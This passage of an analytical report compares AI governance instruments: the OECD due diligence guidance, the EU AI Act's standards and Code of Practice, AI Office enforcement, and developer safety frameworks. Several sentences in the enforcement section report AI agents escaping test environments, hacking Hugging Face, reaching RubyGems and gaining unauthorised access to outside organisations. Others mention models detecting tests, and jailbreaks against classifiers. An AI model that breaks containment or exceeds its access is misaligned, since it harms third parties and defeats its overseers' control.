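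The OECD finds other frameworks less thorough on stakeholder engagement and remedy. The table for step 6, on remedy, has only seven rows, with none for the EU AI Act, the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. A missing row doesn't prove a gap, because the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI has no row at step 6 either, even though the OECD's own entry for it at step 3 mentions access to remedies. But the general finding is plausible. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to give outsiders a way to report harm but doesn't specify what a pupil in the wrong class should get. The OECD aims to put people back where they would have been without the harm. For the pupil, that might mean a move to the right class, some extra teaching and an apology.

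The OECD expects companies to engage affected people by giving them complete information and a chance to comment before major decisions, and by responding to their comments. It accepts that a company with hundreds of AI systems can't do this for each one at every stage.

Fixed tables also go out of date. The EU amended the AI Act only five months after the guidance came out. The OECD planned to solve this with an online tool for understanding AI risks and comparing national frameworks with the guidance, due between 29 June and 3 July 2026. According to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Global* (2026), the OECD published a comparison tool on 1 July, but that tool is about responsible business in general. It covers 20 policies, which users can compare across the six steps and by topics such as human rights and the environment, according to the Croatian National Contact Point's *OECD Launches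 New Tool for Comparing Due Diligence Policies* (2026). It is unclear whether this tool replaced the AI tool or the AI tool is late. The OECD has also launched an AI Policy Toolkit, but it is for policymakers rather than companies, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*.

### Pooling effort without passing on responsibility

The OECD expects small companies to carry out due diligence too, in proportion to their size and the potential harm. It recognises that they may struggle to consult affected people, influence larger business partners and pay for precautions. So it encourages them to share costs and information, within competition law.

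If forty small clinics each sent Company Y a questionnaire about its suppliers, Company Y could ignore most of them. Together, the clinics could send one questionnaire, pay one person who understands labelling work to read the answers, and tell Company Y that forty contracts depend on those answers. Receiving the information in a single format would also make it easier to compare developers.

The OECD suggests concentrating on "control points", the few companies that many others do business with. In AI these may include chip makers and the developers of general-purpose models. If such a company checks its own suppliers properly, its customers don't each have to investigate all of them. But customers also find these companies the hardest to leave, as the OECD admits, so even forty clinics may have little bargaining power over one of them.

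Investors have had some success with joint pressure. From 2022, a coalition of investors approached 44 of the 150 companies in a digital inclusion benchmark, focusing on those with no public AI principles. The OECD reports that this helped push 14 more companies to announce principles by 2023, for a total of 47. But publishing principles is about the easiest concession a company can make, and the figures don't show whether any of the 14 changed its products.

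A company that joins a shared initiative remains responsible for its own part, since the OECD says that "one enterprise's responsibility should not be shifted to others". A clinic may rely on a shared assessment when Company Y discloses too little, but it should keep asking Company Y for the details. If the group's auditor visited Company B and missed that workers were ill, each clinic would still have to act once it found out. The OECD's *The role of sustainability initiatives in mandatory due diligence* discusses the limits of such initiatives in a legal setting and recommends developing a model for judging how credible each one is. Such a model would help clinics that have no expert of their own and little choice but to trust the group's auditor.

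### Complaints to National Contact Points

Unlike most voluntary standards, the OECD Guidelines have a government-run complaints system. Governments that adhere to the Guidelines set up National Contact Points, offices that promote them and handle complaints about companies. ERI's *OECD Annual Report on National Contact Point Activity in 2025* (2026) reports that the network includes 52 countries.

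Any person or organisation can complain about what a company does anywhere in the world to the contact point of a country where the company is based or operates. A labeller at Company B, or a union acting for her, could therefore complain about Company Y to the contact point in Company Y's home country, even if her own country had none.

The national contact point (NCP) first decides whether the complaint merits a closer look. The UK NCP's *Initial assessment* (2026) of a climate charity's complaint against the airline Virgin Atlantic says that this stage does not settle whether the company followed the Guidelines. If the case goes ahead, the NCP offers mediation or a similar procedure. It must then issue a final statement, which may include recommendations.

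Contact points must handle complaints, but companies can choose whether to take part, as OECD Watch (2024), a network of civil society groups, explains in its guide for complainants. Company Y could refuse to attend mediation, and the contact point could not fine it or order it to pay for the workers' treatment. The main pressure on Company Y would come from the final statement, which the clinics could read before renewing their contracts.

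Results also vary. According to the OECD's *2025 Annual Report on NCP Activity* (2026), contact points brought more companies to mediation in 2025 than in previous years, but a smaller share of cases ended in agreement. By the end of the year, 73% of contact points reported that their procedures matched the 2023 version of the Guidelines, and some still lacked adequate resources. The labeller's chances would therefore depend partly on where Company Y was headquartered.

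It is unclear whether anyone has yet used the 2026 guidance in a complaint about AI. One complaint about OpenAI's alleged effects on human rights related to climate change went instead to the UN's Special Procedures, a group of independent human rights experts, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *OpenAI faces complaint to UN Special Procedures*.

### Critics and the case for a voluntary text

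OECD Watch lobbied for two years for a stronger text and was disappointed with the result. Its main complaint is that the guidance neither lists nor gives examples of the many harms AI can do to workers, the environment, competition and human rights. The OECD says it avoided tying the guidance to particular risks so that the text would not become outdated. That is reasonable if the detail appears elsewhere, and the OECD has promised online use cases, which OECD Watch welcomed. Until they appear, a company new to the subject has to work out much of the detail for itself.

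OECD Watch also objects that the guidance does not confront governments' own use of AI, including its misuse by repressive regimes. This seems only partly fair, since the OECD does advise companies to avoid helping to repress peaceful protest and to consider leaving places where they cannot respect human rights. OECD Watch is more convincing when it says that the guidance only implies the gaps in other frameworks. Readers have to compare the tables row by row to find out which frameworks neglect remedy. The OECD may have been tactful because the governments that approved the guidance wrote several of those frameworks. Despite these objections, OECD Watch recommends that campaigners cite the guidance in complaints and policy work.

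The best argument for a voluntary text is probably its reach. Governments that would not agree on a common AI law have agreed on this guidance, and it can recommend more than national laws require. It also allows gradual progress, since the OECD asks companies to keep improving and does not expect them to resolve every risk immediately. The guidance can also influence later legislation. The OECD observes that lawmakers increasingly write this kind of due diligence into law, although it warns companies against treating the guidance as a blueprint for compliance.

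Allison-Hope and colleagues suggest that laws are better suited to setting a general direction, because they are hard to revise, and that voluntary standards are better for specific technical problems, because industry can update them. By that reasoning, the OECD guidance has the content of a law but only the force of a voluntary standard, so it is more convincing as a model for legislators than as a replacement for legislation.

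The record of the older Guidelines gives some reason to want more than a voluntary text. The OECD's *Large companies need to turn commitments to responsible business conduct into action* (2026) reports, from public information, that more than two-thirds of the world's 10,000 largest listed companies have committed to responsible business conduct, but that implementation lags behind. In OECD Watch's *Open letter to the members of the OECD Working Party* (2026), over 100 organisations from more than 55 countries urged governments to adopt and enforce binding measures. Even without such measures, the clinics could write the six steps into their contract with Company Y, as the OECD recommends, and would then have a legal claim if Company Y ignored them.

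## The European Union's technical standards and Code of Practice

The EU AI Act states many of its obligations in general terms and leaves much of the detail to technical standards and a Code of Practice. European standards bodies are writing the standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that affect access to education. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, the Commission relies on the Code, which developers can choose to sign. Companies must comply with the Act but don't have to use the standards or the Code, each of which offers a recognised way to show compliance.

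The Code was in place before the Commission could enforce the rules it explains, but the standards were so late that the EU postponed the rules they were meant to support.

### What a harmonised standard gives a company

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission requests to add detail to an EU law. For example, the law might require a marking tool to be accurate without specifying how much testing is enough. A vendor could guess and pay a lawyer to check the answer, but the authorities might later disagree.

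If a harmonised standard covers a legal requirement, a vendor that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume its tool meets that requirement. They can still challenge the vendor, but they would need to show why following the standard was not enough. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so following a standard on record-keeping does not create a presumption that the tool meets the accuracy requirements.

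Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, publish the standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. Only a listed standard gives the presumption. This gives a public authority a check on these standards that it doesn't have on ISO/IEC 42001.

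Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They call harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act. This is probably most true for small companies. A developer with a large legal department can interpret a vague requirement and defend its interpretation, but a vendor with twelve employees would much rather have a list of specific requirements to follow.

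### Forty-one months for the first standard

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request with a new deadline of August 2025, which they also missed. The second deadline seems to have been unrealistic when the Commission set it, because Euronews (2025) had reported in April that the two bodies did not expect to finish until 2026.

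In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

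The first of the harmonised standards, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had listed it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The European Parliament briefing describes the rest as still under development. It took about 41 months to get from the request to the first listing, slightly longer than ISO/IEC 42001 took from start to finish.

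The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the complexity and breadth of the standards, the standards bodies' limited resources, and a timetable that was tight from the start. JTC 21 also has to reach consensus, and it is one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Some of the Act's requirements have no counterpart in existing international work, so the committee had less to borrow.

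Most of these causes were foreseeable in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 was then nearing the end of a long development, even though it was a single standard that did not have to fit a law. The Commission gave JTC 21 a little under two years to write several standards that had to fit the AI Act.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

ISO/IEC 42001 came out seven months after the Commission's request and covers a subject close to that of EN 18286. Adopting it would have saved a lot of work, but it leaves too much to the company's discretion for the Act's purposes.

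The Act exists to protect people's safety and fundamental rights. But if following ISO/IEC 42001 gave a presumption of conformity, Birch, the vendor with a 5% error rate, could keep its own limit of 6%, and the authorities would assume that it had protected the pupils.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs itself, whereas the Act regulates products. A European authority needs to know whether a particular marking tool is fit to sell, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that.

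EN 18286 will not settle Birch's case alone because, like ISO/IEC 42001, it is a management standard. Much will depend on how the remaining standards deal with accuracy. If they also let each vendor choose its own accuracy figure, the EU will have spent years on standards that share some of ISO/IEC 42001's weaknesses.

Separate European standards make requirements less consistent across borders. A vendor that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot rely on it for the presumption of conformity and has to check its system against EN 18286 as well. It can probably reuse many of its records, but a company that sells in Europe, India and the United States now has one more text to follow.

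### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC consist of 34 national standards bodies, and experts from those countries draft the standards. A committee with members from many countries can still hear mainly from companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute described barriers to civil society participation in this European work.

Outsiders have also struggled to follow the drafting. According to a post on the AI Standards Hub, they used to need insider access to committee meetings, or had to piece together fragments of minutes and draft work programmes. The post's author built a free website that tracks each standard's progress. JTC 21 is preparing its own guide to how the standards fit together. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes this guide as purely informative.

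One critic complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The critic had questioned the Commission in December 2024 and met its staff in January 2025. According to an Ombudsman document, the remaining questions were about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The first standard had appeared in the Official Journal more than a month earlier.

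Secrecy matters more here than at ISO because a harmonised standard changes what a regulator must prove, while nobody has to accept an ISO certificate as proof of anything. The public therefore has a stronger claim to know who wrote a harmonised standard and what they argued about. Greater openness could slow the work further, but publishing drafts and the names of participants' employers would take very little time.

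### How the delay changed the law

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Without standards, companies would have had to comply with generally worded requirements, with no agreed way to show that they had. The EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing the missing standards as one reason.

The Commission had first proposed a more flexible timetable, which CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes. Once the Commission confirmed that standards, or substitutes such as its own guidelines, were available, the rules would have started six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for AI built into regulated products. The latest possible start dates were 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

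Parliament and the Council instead made the two latest dates the fixed ones, as Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, reports. These are the main dates now in force:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for developers of general-purpose models, at first without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, and the Commission's power to enforce those on general-purpose models |
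| 2 December 2026 | New bans, including on systems that create sexual content about people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

A tool that decides which pupils join an advanced class would probably be a stand-alone high-risk system, because access to education is on the Act's list of high-risk areas. Its vendor has gained 16 months to comply. The system for detecting skin cancer is more likely to fall under the 2028 date, if it counts as part of a medical device.

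Fixed dates are easier to plan around, and they keep the start of a public law from depending on how fast a private committee works. They also mean the rules will not start early even if JTC 21 finishes early. If it is late again, legislators will face the same choice they faced in 2026.

The change took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before the old deadline. The Council had given its final approval on 29 June, and the regulation had appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to the law firm Garrigues. A vendor that had paid for lawyers and testing to be ready in August may have concluded that it should have waited, which could discourage companies from preparing early for the next deadline.

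Both the standards and the arrangements for enforcing them are incomplete. National authorities will do much of the enforcement for high-risk systems. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which office would act as their single contact point, although the deadline was August 2025. Finished standards would have been of limited use to someone in a country without an authority to hear complaints.

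### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to the Code of Practice instead. Independent experts drafted the Code, taking comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

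Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety and security framework setting out how it will find and control severe risks. Signatories also promise to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and introduce new safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the Code also requires extensive measures against misuse, whereas misuse gets relatively little attention in the Act itself.

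Commitment 8, on who inside the company is responsible for risk, gives a good idea of how detailed the Code is. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer must assign. The right-hand column is an illustration of how a large developer might do so:

| Responsibility | Who might hold it |
|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A committee of the board |
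| Risk ownership | The executive in charge of the model |
| Risk support and monitoring | A risk team outside the product group |
| Risk assurance | Internal auditors who report to the board |

The developer must describe this arrangement in its framework. It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

An outsider could check some of this quite easily. If the executive who owns the risk is also the only person who checks the work, the written division of roles will show that the arrangement fails. If the risk team has no computing power to run its own tests, the budget will show it. A claim to have a healthy risk culture is much harder to disprove, and a developer could keep making it until an accident happened.

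The Commission's report examines how Commitment 8 should be interpreted and finds that the four responsibilities most need clarification. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule, compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a checklist for developers. The report came out on 28 October 2026, almost three months after enforcement began, so developers had to assign the responsibilities before they could read the explanation. This was a drawback of writing the rules quickly, but having no rules would have been worse.

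### Signing, or proving compliance another way

The Act's legal duties apply whether or not a company signs the Code. Article 53 sets duties for developers of general-purpose models on matters such as technical documentation and copyright. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks. A developer can use the Code or other adequate means to show that it meets these duties.

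Suppose two developers, Cedar and Elm, each train a model with systemic risk. Cedar signs the Code. When the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, asks who is responsible for risk, Cedar sends its framework with the four roles filled in. Cedar and the AI Office then mostly discuss whether Cedar follows that framework.

Elm has 60 employees and considers four separate roles excessive, so it puts one senior scientist in charge of risk and pays an outside panel to review her decisions every month. This may well suit a company of its size better. But Elm has to explain why the arrangement is adequate, produce the panel's minutes, and probably answer more questions than Cedar. If the AI Office is unconvinced, Elm has no agreed text to cite in its defence.

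Elm also can't avoid the Code entirely. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU, says the AI Office now expects them to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If officials do think this way, the Code has become the standard even for companies that reject it, and Elm will have to show that its arrangement performs the functions of the four roles.

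OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice. Meta refused in 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. During the drafting, civil society groups objected that the text made the assessment of some risks to fundamental rights optional.

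Signing the Code gives less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to such standards, but the European Parliament briefing stresses that only a standard can give the presumption of conformity. The three routes compare like this:

| Route | Who writes the detail | What the company gains | What it may still have to prove |
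|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard (none yet for general-purpose models) | JTC 21 or a similar committee | Presumption of conformity on the points covered | That it follows the standard |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, after consultation | A recognised way to show compliance | That it follows the Code, and that this is enough under the Act |
| Its own measures | The company | Freedom to fit the rules to its business | That its measures satisfy the Act |

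The gap between the first two rows may be small in practice, because the Commission is unlikely to punish a developer for faithfully following a text it recommends. But a court might interpret the Act differently, and a signatory would then have less protection than a company that followed a harmonised standard.

### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

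The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's AFP report *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The office asked how companies protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. Such requests are a preliminary step that may or may not lead to a formal investigation.

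Two developers disclosed serious accidents in July. An OpenAI agent, a model that can act on its own over many steps, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

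This episode is good evidence for giving a regulator the power to demand information. Two companies that had signed the Code and were co-operating still gave the regulator less than it thought it needed. Under a purely voluntary standard, they could have declined to provide more.

How far the powers reach is unclear. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Some lawyers disagree, pointing to the Act's exemption for research. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told her that the Act is product legislation, built around ideas such as placing something on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation.

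The Commission's reading suits the purpose of the law better, since an agent that breaks into a company's systems does the same damage before release as after it, but a court may give more weight to the wording. The Code could help in the meantime, because a developer that has promised to reassess its risks after serious incidents would find it awkward to argue that a break-in doesn't count because the model was still in testing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators check whether companies are keeping these commitments. He also warns that a developer told to withdraw a model can say that it has fixed the problem or moved on to another model.

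Soares writes that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required about an accident in May, when its models left their testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. A duty to report does little if the regulator has no other way to find out about incidents. The AI Office has since opened a complaint tool for the public, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and a third channel for companies that build products on general-purpose models. The vendor of the marking tool could use the third channel to complain that a developer had not given it the documentation the Act requires.

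The office is also trying to decide who should test models for it. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser and held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on the workshop. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but wants more political backing, resources and expertise. That seems right, because thirty companies can produce far more documentation than a small office can read, and someone has to notice which answers are evasive.

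### Speed, detail and legitimacy

The Code was developed much faster than the standards. Speed was useful for general-purpose models because a committee that needs 41 months to write a standard will often be describing the previous kind of product. The Commission requested its standards in May 2023, before agents that work alone for hours were in wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act is based on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable once a company starts using it, and that this assumption doesn't hold for agents.

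The slower standards process should produce more detail and more certainty than the Code. It is too early to tell whether JTC 21's standards will contain figures and tests or mostly procedures, because only the quality management standard has appeared. The standards do offer more certainty, which small vendors have good reason to want. The Code's vaguer passages suit large developers, which have the resources to discuss their meaning with the Commission.

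Neither process is clearly more legitimate. JTC 21 works by consensus among many countries, but outsiders have found its process hard to follow. The Code's drafters took comments from a wide range of groups, but the Code binds only those who sign it. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that in both cases the Act leaves companies a lot of discretion, which, together with their role in writing the standards, could weaken the limits on AI agents. The best safeguard for either process is a public authority that can reject the text and investigate the companies, and the Commission can do both if it has enough staff.

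The two processes would probably work better in sequence than as alternatives. A code can come first, while the technology is changing and nobody knows which measures work. Once developers have used it for a few years, a standards committee could turn the parts that proved useful into requirements that carry the presumption of conformity. The Commission would first have to request the standard. If it did so in December 2026 and the work took as long as it did for the first high-risk systems standard, the new standard would be ready in May 2030.

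## Safety frameworks written by individual developers

In May 2024, at a government summit on AI in Seoul, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish its own safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The company would state the point at which a model's severe risks became intolerable and explain how it would keep them below that point. If it couldn't keep them below it, the company would not develop or release the model.

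The signatories of the Seoul commitments agreed to write their own rules. They all accepted the same outline, but each chose its own thresholds, much as ISO/IEC 42001 lets Birch choose its own error rate for the marking tool.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), at least 12 companies had frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (GovAI, 2026) gives the same total, counting Anthropic, which published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 others. These figures suggest that several Seoul signatories missed the deadline.

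### Following the bioweapons threshold through one framework

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The current text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July.

Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human survival or to the stability of global systems. A marking tool that put a thousand children in the wrong class would fall well outside its scope. Of the policy's four thresholds, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and one concerns AI that automates research, including research on AI itself.

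A model crosses Anthropic's lower weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The words "significantly" and "serious" leave Anthropic a lot of room for judgement.

The higher threshold, for new kinds of weapon, is more precise. It applies if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. The resulting weapon must also be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline is sensible because if each new model were compared with the last, it would look only slightly more dangerous, and none might ever cross the threshold.

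Anthropic's staff have to collect evidence and make an argument to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The policy doesn't specify a test or a pass mark. Earlier versions relied on tests chosen in advance, but in October 2024 Anthropic began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

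Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models might help someone create a biological weapon. Proving that a model is safe may be getting harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models more often recognise when they are being tested, so a harmless answer in a test is weaker evidence of harmless behaviour afterwards.

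The safeguards for the lower threshold are known as ASL-3 protections. Their central part is a set of classifiers, smaller AI models that read questions and answers and block dangerous ones. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes the four layers it planned in 2024:

- Access controls fit the safeguards to the customer, so that a vetted vaccine laboratory might get answers that a stranger would not.
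- Classifiers check each question and answer as the conversation happens.
- A cheap model scans conversations afterwards and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model.
- Staff look for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's restrictions, and patch them quickly.

Anthropic also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any classifiers.

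The lower threshold therefore affects companies further down the value chain. If a vendor built a biology tutor on the model, the classifiers might block some harmless questions from pupils, and the vendor would need to ask for an exemption.

The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep the company to its public mission. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

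Anthropic publishes its reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. The public version has redactions, but Anthropic must disclose that each one exists, and at least 200 employees see the full text. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case on misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) into eight numbered claims and lists ways the case could be wrong. This detail makes the case easier to criticise than a general assurance would be.

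Anthropic must get an outside review of the report only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions leave outsiders unable to judge the company's conclusions. A review is not required in other cases, such as when a model crosses only the bioweapons threshold, but the trust can ask for one. About once a year, Anthropic also hires an outsider to check whether it followed its own procedures. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, that check does not examine whether the results were safe.

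### The frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The three leading developers' frameworks have a similar structure but use different levels:

| Developer | Framework | Levels | What happens when a model reaches one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Four thresholds | Anthropic carries out its plan for that threshold |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025; rewrite under way in August 2026 | High and Critical | High requires safeguards before release; Critical requires them during development too |
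| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Critical capability levels, plus tracked levels in some fields | Safety and security measures, some of which start before a model reaches a critical level |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. The company's leaders make the decision.

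In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI reduced its levels to two and removed persuasion, such as using a model to sway voters, from the framework. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would handle persuasion through its rules on how models behave, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. One argument for this change is that political persuasion is hard to measure and rarely resembles a weapon. But OpenAI gave up a threshold that could have held back a release.

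OpenAI left a more serious gap at the top of its scale. The analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 text specified responses to High capability but not yet to Critical. A High rating in biology triggered security controls and, before any outside release, safeguards against misuse, while a High rating in AI self-improvement triggered only security controls.

OpenAI needed the missing part of its framework sixteen months later, when it announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was about to release (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead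 of about 20%. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing its doubts within a day of reaching them, and few standards committees could have responded in under a month. But the company already had more than a year to decide what a Critical model would require. Instead, it worked out the rules when a model was nearly finished and it had the most to lose from strict ones.

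The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind narrowed the definitions of its critical capability levels to the threats that need the strictest treatment (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels in some fields, probably because it had found that levels defined only for the gravest threats were of little help in tracking how close a model was to them. Like the other two companies, Google can make such changes by publishing a new version of its framework.

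### What a company may do when a rival does less

OpenAI's April 2025 revision also says the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

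Suppose Elm, one of the two developers from the previous section, releases a model that can help make a biological weapon and gives it no classifiers. Cedar's model is equally capable but has classifiers, which cost money and sometimes block honest chemists. Some customers leave for Elm. Cedar could reason that weakening its classifiers would do little extra harm because an attacker will use Elm's model anyway.

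Taken alone, Cedar's reasoning may be right. But a third developer could then cite both Elm and Cedar to justify relaxing its own rules, and each company that does so makes it easier for the next. Attackers would also have more models to try, which matters if Elm later fixes its mistake. And Cedar itself judges whether its change makes the world more dangerous, at a time when it is losing customers.

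The most useful part of OpenAI's clause is the promise to announce the change, because it gives regulators and customers a chance to object. Without such a clause, a company under the same pressure might quietly apply its rules less strictly. OpenAI was already facing complaints about haste when it published the revision. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025), a news report from April, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had given testers less than a week to check a major model. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety.

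### What Anthropic promises alone and what it asks of everyone

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy contained a stronger promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations for all developers "unilaterally".

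The two sets of measures look like this in version 3.4:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons, people with basic training | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones | Show that neither use nor theft of the model makes individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| New weapons, expert teams | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on spotting threats early | Do the same for well-funded attackers, probably with security near level 4 of the five defined by the research organisation RAND |
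| Automated research | Log critical development work and have AI scan the logs; pursue ambitious security research; publish risk reports with outside review | Protect models even against leading states and against insiders, up to the chief executive |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously at the lowest threshold. The gap between what it recommends and what it promises is much wider at higher thresholds, where the danger is greater and the measures are expensive and may slow the company down.

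Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. The argument has some force, but Anthropic acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise before anyone could see whether it would hold or whether rivals might have followed.

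Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match those safeguards, delaying if necessary. If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but might not delay.

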